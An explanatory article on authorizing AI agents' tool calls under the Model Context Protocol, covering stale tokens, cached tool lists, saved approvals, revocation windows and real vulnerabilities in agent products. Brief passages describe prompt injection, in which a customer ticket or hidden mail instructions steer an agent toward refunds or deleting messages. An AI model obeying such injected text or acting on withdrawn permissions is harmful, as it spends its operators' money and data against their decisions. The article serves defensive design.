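# Checking an AI agent's authority on every tool call

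## Tools, permissions and the copies that go out of date

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it choose and make tool calls over several steps. A tool is an operation outside the model that the agent can request, such as issuing a refund. A program called the client sends the agent's tool calls to a server, which performs them. Many clients and servers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of them are built to take actions, not only to look things up.

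A grant is a recorded decision, by someone entitled to make it, that an agent may do something, such as use a particular tool. Software often works from copies of that decision instead of the record itself, such as a credential issued an hour ago, a list of tools fetched five minutes ago, or an "always allow" box that a user ticked months ago. Withdrawing the grant doesn't change these copies. A stored token, tool list, approval or setting that no longer matches the current grant is a stale copy, and a system that relies on it will keep allowing what its owner has forbidden. The remedy is per-call authorization, which means deciding at each tool call, from current records, whether to allow that call.

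### One call, from the request to the refund

For example, an online shop might allow its AI support assistant to read tickets, edit tickets and issue refunds. A support worker tells it that a customer's kettle arrived broken and asks it to refund the $40.

The client has already asked the server for its tool list, which gives each tool's name, description and input format. The client passes this list to the model with the worker's message. The model picks the refund tool and writes out the arguments, here an order number and an amount. It bases these choices only on text: the conversation, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The model can decline to propose a call, but this shouldn't count as a control, because the text it relies on can mislead it. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the planning model's proposals as needing checks, whatever the model's intentions.

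Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) splits the client side into a host application, which keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent, and a separate client inside it for each server. The two run together and count as one for questions of authority. The client side holds the user's settings, any saved approvals and the access token, a credential that it sends with each request. The token contains labels, called scopes, for the kinds of operation it covers. The client can refuse to send a call or ask a person first, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The client normally can't read the company's permission records, so a change reaches it only through a notification.

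The server receives the tool's name, the arguments and the token. By design it does not receive the whole conversation, so it cannot check whether the worker really asked for this refund. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 also removed the opening handshake and the protocol-level session, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This helps per-call authorization because the protocol no longer has a session that a server might treat as standing permission.

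Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to validate the token on arrival and confirm that it lists that server as its intended audience. A separate authorization server, which may run on the same machine, issues the token. These rules apply only if a builder has enabled authorization, which is optional in MCP. A server that runs locally over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

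The payment system is the last to receive the request. The client's token is valid only for the MCP server, so the server would normally use its own credential to call the payment system. The payment system can refuse a refund on its own grounds, such as a nonexistent order or an earlier refund. But because the request comes from a server it trusts, it can't tell a refund that the shop's manager would allow from one that the manager has just forbidden.

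An enforcement point is any component on this path that can stop a call and applies the decision. The server, or a gateway directly in front of it, is the natural place for one. Both stand between the agent and the money, and the company usually runs them itself, whereas the client may be a program on somebody's laptop. The decision there should be about the exact effect, which is the specific change requested, including its operation, target and arguments. For example, it should be about a $40 refund on one particular order rather than refunds in general.

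### Identity, permission and authority

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do what it asks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes the two in its glossary. HTTP blurs the distinction by labeling status code 401 "Unauthorized". An MCP server returns a 401 when a token is missing, invalid or expired, which is largely a failure of authentication. It returns a 403, "Forbidden", when the token is valid but has insufficient permission.

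A second distinction, between permission and authority, matters more for agents. A permission is an entry on record, while authority is what an agent can actually bring about at a given moment, whatever its settings. Suppose the shop's payment system pays out automatically whenever a ticket's status changes to "refund agreed". An assistant that may edit tickets has the authority to cause refunds, even if no record gives it a refund permission. A stale token also leaves an agent with authority that its recorded permissions don't include.

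Miller and Shapiro objected in *Paradigm Regained* that the analysis of access control had covered only the "protection state", the arrangement of the graph of who may access what. In *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, with separate bounds for what is possible now and what may eventually become possible. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier asked about eventual access, using the example of whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could access file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, and whether O'Hara can change who can make that change. The same three questions apply to an agent that can edit its own configuration file.

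### The shop at 12:01:01

The client fetches the tool list at 12:00:00. The list has a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets the client treat it as fresh until 12:05:00. The assistant's access token includes the refund scope and expires at 13:00:00. At 12:01:00 a manager withdraws the refund permission.

One second later the current grants cover reading and editing tickets and nothing else. These copies still show refunds as allowed:

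| Copy | Where it sits | What it still contains | When it lapses by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Client | The refund scope | 13:00:00 |
| Tool list | Client | The refund tool | 12:05:00 |
| Tool descriptions given to the model | The model's working text | The refund tool | When the client rebuilds that text |
| Saved approval, if a user chose "always allow" | Client settings | Refunds without asking | Perhaps never |
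| Remembered decision, if the server keeps them | Server | "Allowed" for an earlier refund check | Whenever the server discards it |

The first three rows follow from the facts of the example. The last two depend on how the builder set things up.

Now the worker asks for the kettle refund. The model finds a refund tool in its text and proposes the call. The client finds the tool in a list that is still fresh and sends the request with the token. The server confirms that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this server and valid for refunds. If the server checks nothing else, it passes the refund to the payment system under its own credential, and the money is paid out. This can happen without any component malfunctioning, because none of them checked the one record that changed.

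If the server relies on the token alone, this can go on for another 59 minutes. If the manager had acted just after the authorization server issued the token, it could have gone on for the token's whole lifetime. That worst case is the revocation window, the longest time a withdrawn permission can still be used. A new tool list at 12:05:00 may not shorten it. MCP lets a server tailor the list to the scopes the caller presents, so a server that reads those scopes from the out-of-date token will list the refund tool again.

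### What computer security already knew

Shared computers had this problem fifty years ago. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting them, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder also urged skepticism toward proposals to speed up a system by remembering the results of authority checks: "If a change in authority occurs, such remembered results must be systematically updated."

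An access token is the remembered result of an authority check. The authorization server decided earlier that the assistant could issue refunds, and recorded that decision as a scope. The tool list and the saved approval are remembered results of other checks. A builder can avoid relying on outdated results either by tracking down every copy when a grant changes or by checking the grant itself on every call. Tracking down copies requires a complete inventory of them, including those on machines the company does not run. Checking the grant adds a lookup to each call, and refunds stop when the permission records are unreachable. Checking every time still seems worthwhile for anything that moves money, particularly as a lookup is usually quick compared with the time a language model takes to choose the call. It may not be worthwhile for a weather tool. Saltzer and Schroeder did not consider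 their principles absolute rules, writing that "they serve best as warnings".

Another of the eight principles, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they gave was to limit damage, since an accident or error can do only what the program's privileges permit. Having fewer privileged programs also means fewer unintended interactions and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know". In the shop, an assistant that only summarizes tickets should not have a refund scope, so there is none to go stale. With fewer permissions, a stale copy allows fewer actions, and complete mediation limits how long it can be used.

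A check on every access can still go wrong if it tests the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

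Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could not simply reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It could not reject the billing file by name, because SYSX held other sensitive files. The problem was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's, and could not state which it meant to use for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give only one they already had.

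The shop's server is in the same position as the compiler. It holds a payment credential that is good for any refund, and it takes an order number from an agent. If it checks only that its own credential is sufficient, the check always passes, both before and after 12:01:00. Surapani and colleagues extend the comparison to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a customer's ticket, steer its tool calls. The ticket's author has no authority to issue refunds but uses the authority of whoever the agent is working for.

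Capabilities do not by themselves solve the problem of revocation, since an unforgeable reference that someone already holds also reflects a past decision. Some analysts claimed to have proved that capability systems cannot support revocation at all. Miller and Shapiro rejected that result and blamed it on the narrow analysis described above. In an MCP server, a bearer token with a broad refund scope shares a capability's drawback, because it works until something stops it, but lacks the benefit of limiting the holder to one particular refund.

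A time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has stopped being true. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces the idea to two security projects of the 1970s and gives the standard Unix example. A privileged program checks that the user may write to a file in the temporary directory, then opens the file by name. Before the program opens it, an attacker deletes the file and puts a link to the system's password file under the same name, so the program opens the password file instead. The flaw is exploitable only if there is an interval between the check and the use, and the attacker can change something relevant during it.

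The stale token can be seen as the same kind of flaw, with an unusually long interval between check and use. The check took place when the authorization server issued the token, and the use can come at any time until 13:00:00. Per-call authorization shortens the interval to the time between the server's lookup and the commit point, the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. In the interval that remains, a lookup just before 12:01:00 can still approve a refund that leaves just after it, even if no manager is malicious.

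### Client input may narrow authority but never widen it

G(a, t) is the set of exact effects that the current grants allow agent a at time t, and C is the set that the client's own materials (token scopes, tool list, saved approvals and settings) would allow. The server may perform a requested effect only if it is in G(a, t) ∩ C, so nothing the client sends can add to what the grants allow. At 12:01:01 the token's scopes cover reading, editing and refunding, but the grants cover only reading and editing, so the agent may only read and edit. If a client in read-only mode sends a token with only the read scope, the agent may only read. The server should honour that restriction, because the user or the client may have good reason for it.

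A stale copy can also block actions that the grants allow. If the manager restores refunds at 12:30:00 but the assistant has already switched to a token without the refund scope, the server will refuse refunds. This is inconvenient but safe. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mechanism built on explicit permission tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly, while one built on exclusions tends to fail by allowing, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A support worker who cannot issue a refund will complain within minutes, but nobody complains when a refund goes through.

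The rule assumes that the server has the right a. A token identifies the agent and lists its scopes, but the rule narrows only the scopes. An attacker who steals another agent's token and presents it successfully gets that agent's grants, and the intersection offers no further protection. The rule therefore works only if the server fully verifies the agent's identity first.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies the same reasoning to handles, the identifiers a server gives out so that later calls can refer to something it has stored, such as a shopping basket. On a server that authenticates its callers, MCP treats a handle as "a name, not a capability", so knowing a basket's handle isn't enough to get access to the basket, and the server should check the caller's authorization against the handle on every call.

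The rule also applies to human approval in the client, which builders may find less obvious. Approval can only release a call that the grants already cover, so when the support worker clicks "approve" at 12:01:01, the click cannot replace the grant that the manager withdrew a second earlier. If the manager decides that the customer with the broken kettle should get the $40 after all, the manager needs to record a new grant, limited to that refund if necessary, so that the next lookup finds it.

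## Finding the long-lived permissions an assistant holds

When the shop's manager withdrew the refund permission at 12:01:00, several copies of it remained. A working assistant usually has more copies, and some never expire. With an inventory, the builder can see how long each permission would keep working after someone withdrew it. A company that checks current grants on every call still needs an inventory, because the check covers only the calls that pass through it. A forgotten key or a nightly job may reach the payment system by another route.

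### Making the inventory

The easiest way to start is to list the systems where tool calls take effect, such as the payment system, and find out which credentials each one accepts and which programs hold them. This turns up keys missing from the permission records. The builder then checks the authorization server's record of issued tokens, the settings files on every machine that runs the client, and any queue or scheduler that can start work with nobody present.

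Each entry should record who granted the permission, where copies of it are kept, what ends it, and its revocation window. The table below lists these details for the shop. It assumes that a refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, lasts 30 days, that the server's queue holds a job for at most a day, and that whatever receives each item accepts it without checking the current grants.

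| Item | Who granted it | Where copies sit | What ends it | Revocation window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Support worker, at sign-in | Client's credential store | Expiry after 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Refresh token | Support worker, at sign-in | Client's credential store | Revocation, or expiry after 30 days | 30 days and 60 minutes |
| API key for the payment system | Finance manager, at installation | Server's settings file and its backups | Someone replaces the key | No limit |
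| "Always allow" for refunds | Support worker, in a dialog | Client settings | Someone clears it | No limit |
| Approved server entry | Support worker, in a dialog | Client settings, perhaps a shared code repository | Someone removes it | No limit |
| Queued refund | Support worker, by asking for it | Server's queue | Execution, cancellation or the queue's time limit | 1 day |
| Nightly refund job | A developer | Scheduler, with its own key | Someone deletes it | No limit |

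Four of the seven entries have no limit, and none of those four is a token, so shortening token lifetimes does not affect them.

The names alone in the second column can show a problem. For example, if the only name beside a refund permission is the support worker's, no one has granted that permission.

API keys, the fixed secret strings that programs send to identify themselves, probably need the most attention. A local MCP server often gets its key from a settings file on someone's laptop, and editing the permission records has no effect on that key. An assistant that can read files and run commands on the laptop may be able to use the key directly, bypassing the server that should check each call. Replacing a key cuts off every program that shares it, so people tend to delay it. Giving each agent its own key makes replacement much less disruptive.

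Queued and scheduled work can outlast the conversation that started it, and even the employment of the person who set it up. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a fault in Jenkins, a software build server, that let it rebuild an approved script after someone had revoked the approval. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, likewise keeps an approval given during a pause in a workflow, with no expiry or withdrawal. The inventory should therefore include paused workflows and name the account and key that each scheduled job uses.

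### From 59 minutes to 30 days

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts and services. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for access tokens. A token can be a handle that refers to data on the authorization server, which the receiving server must query each time. Or it can be self-contained, carrying its scopes and expiry time under the issuer's signature, so the receiving server can decide whether to accept it without that query.

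The shop uses self-contained tokens. The blog API Evangelist (2026) points out that a signature proves that the issuer made a statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the issuer still stands by it: "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". The shop's unwanted refunds therefore continue for 59 minutes, until the token expires at 13:00:00.

The refresh token can make this much longer. Shortly before 13:00:00, the client sends it to the authorization server to get another access token. If the server then reads the shop's current grants, the new token has no refund scope, and refunds end at 13:00:00. If it copies the scopes from the worker's original consent, the new token covers refunds until about 14:00, the next one until about 15:00, and so on. The last renewal can come just before the refresh token expires, which gives the 30 days and 60 minutes in the table.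 Some authorization servers also issue a new refresh token at each renewal. If each new refresh token is valid for another 30 days, refunds can continue for as long as the assistant stays in use.

The builder of an MCP server may not know which clients have refresh tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol, the authorization server decides whether to issue them. The protocol discourages MCP servers from requesting them in the challenges they send to clients, since a server doesn't need them to do its work. For the inventory, this information has to come from the authorization server.

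Revoking the refresh token stops further renewals but may not stop the current access token. The OAuth revocation standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), after an administrator disables an account in Microsoft's identity service and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token that an attacker already holds keeps working for up to 90 minutes.

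A successful reply from the revocation service doesn't prove that access has ended, either. Lodderstedt and colleagues specify the same success code, 200, for revoked and invalid tokens, so a client that sends the wrong string gets no warning. They also allow for a delay before the revocation reaches every server.

### Three ways to end a token's power

The simplest approach is to issue tokens that expire quickly. The OAuth guide *Revoking Access* explains that if a server validates tokens without consulting any other system, the company can only block renewals and wait for the outstanding tokens to expire. Five-minute tokens would shorten that wait in the shop, but each client would have to renew twelve times an hour instead of once. An outage of the authorization server lasting more than five minutes would also stop all work. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, Microsoft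 tried shorter lifetimes, but they made its services less pleasant and less reliable to use without eliminating the risks.

Alternatively, the server can send the token to the authorization server that issued it each time the token is used. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this method, called token introspection, as RFC 7662. The authorization server must make every check that applies to the token, including whether it has expired, whether it has been revoked, and whether it is valid at the server that sent it. The reply indicates whether the token is active. The authorization server must also authenticate the sender, because an attacker could otherwise submit guesses until one matched an active token.

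Introspection adds a network request to each call, puts more load on the authorization server, and makes calls fail if that server is down. The server checking the token can cache the answers to reduce the traffic, but Richer warns that a revoked token will then still work while that server relies on an old reply. Highly sensitive systems can turn caching off.

Introspection can also miss the change in the shop's case, because the manager withdrew one of three permissions without revoking the token. The authorization server will keep reporting the token as active unless the change reaches it. Its reply can include the token's scopes, but these help only if the authorization server derives them from the current grants and the MCP server uses them instead of the scopes in the token.

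In the third approach, the issuer notifies servers when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, approved final specifications for this in September 2025. Its Shared Signals Framework covers how systems send security events to each other. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events. A "session revoked" event ends a session. A "token claims change" event gives new values for statements in a token, such as the user's role.

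The shop's case fits the second event, since the assistant should keep its two ticket permissions, but some products may not support that event. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum features for compatible products, describes use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in device compliance. If "session revoked" is the only relevant event available, the shop can end the assistant's whole session and have it sign in again for a token with the remaining scopes.

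Microsoft runs pushed revocation at scale for services such as Exchange and Teams. When an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens, Entra sends an event to the service. If the client later presents an unexpired access token, the service finds the event, refuses the token and returns a challenge that makes the client bypass its cached copy. The client then returns to Entra, which re-evaluates the conditions and makes the user sign in again. Entra, the service and the client must all support this exchange, and Microsoft lists combinations of applications and services that don't.

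The speed depends on what changed. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response to critical events, such as a disabled account or a password reset, but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership can take up to a day, so if a company manages permissions through groups, withdrawing a refund permission could take that long. Microsoft's workaround is to revoke the user's sessions as well, which triggers the faster response.

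Microsoft also extends token lifetimes in these sessions from the usual hour to as much as 28 hours, reasoning that events now end access, so elapsed time matters less. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". Microsoft's reasoning holds only if the event reaches every service that accepts the token, because a service that misses the event will keep accepting the token until it expires.

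| Method | Main cost | Worst-case window | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Frequent renewals, which fail if the authorization server is down | The token's lifetime | 5 minutes for a five-minute token |
| Introspection | A request to the authorization server on each call | The time for which the server caches the answer | 1 minute with a one-minute cache; close to zero with none |
| Pushed events | Support in the issuer, the server and the client | The delivery delay, or the token's lifetime if the event is lost | 15 minutes for Microsoft's critical events; 28 hours if one is lost |

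These figures assume that the authorization server receives notice of the withdrawal immediately and stops issuing tokens with the old scope. If so, introspection without a cache is best for refunds. Pushed events make more sense for a busy service where most calls only read data, preferably with tokens that last an hour or less in case an event is lost.

### Why lifetimes add up

The authorization server may itself use a copy of the shop's permission records. Suppose it refreshes that copy every ten minutes, and does so at 12:00:59, one second before the manager withdraws the refund permission. It will then treat refunds as allowed until 12:10:59. If a client renews its token at 12:10:58, the new token includes the refund scope and lasts until 13:10:58. Refunds then continue for almost 70 minutes after the withdrawal, although neither the server's copy nor the token lasts longer than 60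 minutes.

In general, if the first copy comes from the grant record and each later copy refills from the one before, with lifetimes L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the revocation window can approach

W = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ.

The window is longest when each copy refills just before the previous one expires. Cutting the shop's token lifetime from 60 minutes to five would shorten the window from 70 minutes to 15, and ten of the remaining minutes would come from a cache that nobody had thought of as a permission.

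Copying a permission doesn't extend its lifetime if the copy must expire no later than the original. Under Richer's rule, a server must not cache an introspection reply beyond the token's expiry time if the reply gives one. Suppose the shop's server caches each "allowed" answer for five minutes and stores one at 13:10:57, a second before the token expires. Under the rule, it must discard that answer at 13:10:58. Without the rule, refunds could continue until 13:15:57.

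The same rule would not work between the authorization server's cache and the token, because a token issued at 12:10:58 would have to expire one second later. It would be better for the authorization server to read the grant record whenever it issues or renews a token, which reduces L₁ to zero.

### How MCP clients accumulate scopes

Tokens can also gain permissions over time. At 12:20 the support worker asks the assistant to correct a customer's delivery address, which needs a scope that its token lacks. The server refuses with a 403 response naming the missing scope. The client then starts the Model Context Protocol's step-up authorization flow. It asks the authorization server for a token that covers both the scopes it has requested before and those named in the refusal. If it gets the token, it retries the call.

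The client requests the union of its earlier scopes and the new ones so that the worker doesn't have to keep reauthorizing the assistant. When a server refuses a call, it lists the scopes for the current operation and need not repeat earlier ones. If the client requested only the address scope, its new token would no longer cover ticket edits. The next edit would fail, and the worker would have to authorize the assistant again, perhaps several times an hour as the work moved between tickets and addresses. For the same reason, the protocol recommends that servers list every scope an operation needs in a single refusal.

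This is a reasonable choice, but no step in the flow removes a scope. The union also includes scopes the client previously requested, even if it no longer has them. At 12:20 the shop's client therefore requests ticket reading, ticket editing, addresses and refunds, although the manager withdrew refunds 19 minutes earlier. An authorization server that checks the current grants will leave refunds out. One that relies only on the worker's approval will show the worker all four scopes and, if the worker accepts them, issue a new token that allows refunds for a full hour.

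A token can be broad from the start because the client requests every scope the server advertises if the server's first challenge names none. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a server's builder may have put every scope on it. A broad scope can also imply narrower ones, and servers must account for this when deciding whether a token is sufficient. The inventory should therefore list the operations each token allows as well as its scope labels. Recording when the assistant last used each scope helps the company decide which ones to drop at the next sign-in.

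### Saved approvals in agent products

Client software usually stores the "always allow" choices, approved server entries and queued actions, and it has often mishandled them. Santos-Grueiro reviewed security advisories, which are vendors' public notices of flaws, for three agent products: the AI code editor Cursor, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw. The review included flaws that the vendor had fixed and that had let the product cause a lasting effect outside the scope of an approval, an allowlist or an operator's policy. It excluded forged approvals and actions that ran without approval.

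Seventeen advisories qualified. In five, the approval stayed in effect after something it depended on changed, such as a script that someone rewrote. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product executed. In one OpenClaw case, the text the user approved left out some of the command's arguments, and in another, an approval for one machine also worked on a second.

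Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are across agent products. The exact count also depends on judgement. An AI agent that applied the same rules separately agreed with 18 of the 21 decisions about which advisories to include.

An expiry date or a revocation check would not have prevented any of the twelve cases. Three of the OpenClaw flaws, all fixed in version 2026.8.1, involved approvals that the software kept for reuse. One "Allow Always" choice applied to a command with any arguments, one reusable approval applied in any directory, and one standing permission for file transfers applied to any connected machine. Each entry in the inventory should therefore record what the software stores, which may be broader than what the dialog showed the user. Restricting an approval to one exact effect is a separate problem.

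In the Cursor case, an approval stayed valid after someone changed the command it covered. Cursor can start local MCP servers from entries in a project's configuration file, each with a name, a command and its arguments, and it asks the user to approve an entry the first time it appears. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name alone, so anyone able to edit the file could later change the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the record in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and matches the Cursor advisory in Santos-Grueiro's review.

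The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. This is stricter than necessary, and frequent prompts may teach people to click through them, but it avoids guessing which edits are harmless.

OpenClaw can queue an action for a node, a connected device that carries out commands for the assistant, and deliver it later. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), the software did not check a queued action against the current command policy at delivery. If an operator tightened the policy while the action was waiting, the action still went through under the old rules. The vendor rated the severity low.

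OpenClaw version 2026.3.22 checks each queued action at delivery against the current allowlist and the commands the node has declared, and includes a test for the old behaviour. Time in the queue therefore no longer adds to the revocation window. A short interval remains because the gateway checks the action when handing it over, and the node executes it afterwards.

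## Keeping an old tool list from acting as a permission

The inventory of the shop's permissions omits the tool list because the list is meant only to describe tools. The list starts to act as a permission when a builder relies on it to control access, for example by removing a tool from it without also refusing calls to that tool. This has mattered more since July 2026, when MCP gave clients a standard way to store and reuse lists.

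### How a client gets, stores and refreshes the list

When a client sends a `tools/list` request, the server replies with the tools and two caching fields: `ttlMs`, a lifetime in milliseconds, and `cacheScope`, which is either "private" or "public". The client records when the reply arrived and treats the list as fresh until the lifetime has passed. It doesn't have to refetch the list as soon as it expires. Model Context Protocol advises clients to check the list's age when they next need it, and to refetch then if it has expired. They may refetch earlier if they suspect a change, for example after an unexpected error from a tool call. A long list arrives in pages with separate lifetimes, so a client can hold one page from before a change and another from after it.

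A server can also announce changes. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) describes how a client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and asks for notifications of tool-list changes. The server's first message on the stream confirms which kinds of notification it will send. A change notification doesn't include the updated list, so the client has to discard its copy, however recent, and request a new one. Missed notifications aren't stored, so a client that loses its connection should subscribe again and refetch the list.

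Five rules in the July 2026 revision determine how far anyone can rely on a list:

- The list may vary with the credentials on the request, but not with the connection or as a side effect of another request.
- The lifetime is only a hint. The server may change its tools before the lifetime ends.
- A client may go on using an expired list if its attempt to refetch fails.
- Any client or gateway may store a public list and serve it to other users with other tokens, even if the server sent it in reply to an authenticated request. A private list is good only for the same authorization.
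- The server must control access to each tool, and must not rely on `cacheScope` alone to do so.

The official Python software kit is stricter than these rules in some respects. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, it defaults to a lifetime of zero and a private scope. The kit stores no list for longer than 24 hours, and if a refetch fails, it reports an error instead of using the expired list. The same page calls the scope field "a label, not a lock". But the kit stores private lists under a user identifier that stays fixed while the client runs, so a new token for the same user doesn't by itself clear the old list.

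### Why MCP removed sessions

The rule about connections replaced an older arrangement in which a client and server shared a session, and the tool list could change during that session. For example, calling a tool named `connect_database` could make a query tool appear in the next list. A client therefore couldn't assume that a list from one session was valid in another, and had to fetch it again for each session. Alexander (2026) argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that this was wasteful, since most servers have a fixed set of tools. With sessions, an agent that starts 20 helper agents and connects each to five servers would need 100 list requests. Without sessions, it needs five, because the helpers can reuse its lists.

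Clients also differed in how long they kept a session. ChatGPT opened a new one for each tool call, most desktop clients kept one for as long as the program ran, and web clients typically started one with every page load. A server's developer therefore couldn't predict how long anything tied to a session would last. Few servers seem to have tied anything to sessions. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source repositories that Alexander cites, 90% didn't use the session identifier in their own code.

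Without sessions, a server has to control some access when a tool is called, because it can no longer do so by leaving the tool off a client's list. Under the new rules, the database server always lists its query tool, which takes a connection identifier as an argument. A query without a valid identifier fails.

### A withdrawn tool that the client still shows

In the shop, suppose the server builds each new list from the current grants and sends no notification, and the client refetches the list as soon as its five-minute copy expires.

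| Time | Event | Refund tool in the client's list | Refund call if the server checks only the token | Refund call if the server checks current grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Client fetches the list | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 12:01:00 | Manager withdraws refunds | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| 12:05:00 | Client refetches the list | No | Succeeds | Fails |
| 13:00:00 | Token expires | No | Fails | Fails |

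The refund tool disappears from the list at 12:05:00, but the last two columns stay the same. Only checking authority on each call stops refunds at 12:01:00.

If the server makes that check, the old list is a usability failure. The model plans around the listed refund tool and proposes a call that the server refuses, while the support worker waits. A notification at 12:01:00 would remove the tool from the list almost at once, though perhaps not from the model's working text. If the server doesn't make the check, refunds continue. This is a security failure, and the remedy is to add the check rather than update the list.

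The tool can also stay visible for longer than five minutes. If the server is unreachable at 12:05:00, the client may keep using the old list. A gateway can add a second lifetime to the first, because a client counts the lifetime from when it receives the list. If a restarted client gets a gateway's copy at 12:04:59 with the original five-minute lifetime, the client can show the refund tool until 12:09:59.

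Some companies add another copy of the tool list in the form of a search index. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that lets the model search this index and run the tools it finds. The gateway updates the index every 15 minutes, so a change can take that long to appear unless someone forces a refresh. Refetching the client's own list, which contains the search tool, doesn't update the index.

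### Why a fresh list does not authorize a call

A tool list that is correct when it arrives at 12:00:59 can be wrong one second later. Setting the list's lifetime to zero shortens the delay between fetching the list and calling a tool, but doesn't eliminate it, because the model needs time to choose a tool and a person may take minutes to approve the call.

Even a current tool list doesn't contain enough information to decide whether a call is authorized. The manager might allow refunds of up to $50 on the worker's own tickets. The list would still contain the same refund tool, but it wouldn't show whether a $40 refund on this order meets those conditions. A public list is even less informative because it is the same for every user and may include tools that most of them have no right to use.

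A program can send a call without a current tool list. It needs only the tool's name and suitable arguments, which it can get from an old list or public source code, or by guessing.

### A tool that works although no list shows it

mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run software together. It had three settings for restricting the available tools, including a read-only mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that versions before 3.6.0 applied these settings to `tools/list` but not to `tools/call`. Turning on read-only mode removed the other tools from the list, but any client that knew their names could still call them. The entry describes the control as "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

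This is a security failure, and neither notifications nor refetching would help, because the list was as the operator intended. The server has to apply the restriction when the call arrives. It seems safest to use the same function to build the list and to decide whether to allow the call, so that any later change applies to both.

A company that can't add a check to somebody else's server can add one on its own side. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), the host application keeps a closed list of allowed tools for each server and denies every other call, even if the server advertised the tool. For example, if a mail server is approved only for searching and hidden instructions lead a model to request the deletion of all messages, the host denies the call before anything reaches the network. But the list is another copy of the permission, so someone has to update it when the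 grant changes.

### A tool that changes under the same name

Suppose a new version of the refund tool accepts an optional bank account number. If a worker chose "always allow" when refunds could go only to the customer's original card, that approval now covers payments to any account. Old calls still work, so the developer may not consider the update significant.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer. The server's command tool gained an argument that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. A safety rule written for one shell may not work in another.

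Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 MCP server packages, 604 releases in all, from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's input format, of which 580 left all old calls valid. Of those 580, 412 also allowed new inputs, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that could affect the target, the destination of data or the way the action runs. Most of the 76 come from a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

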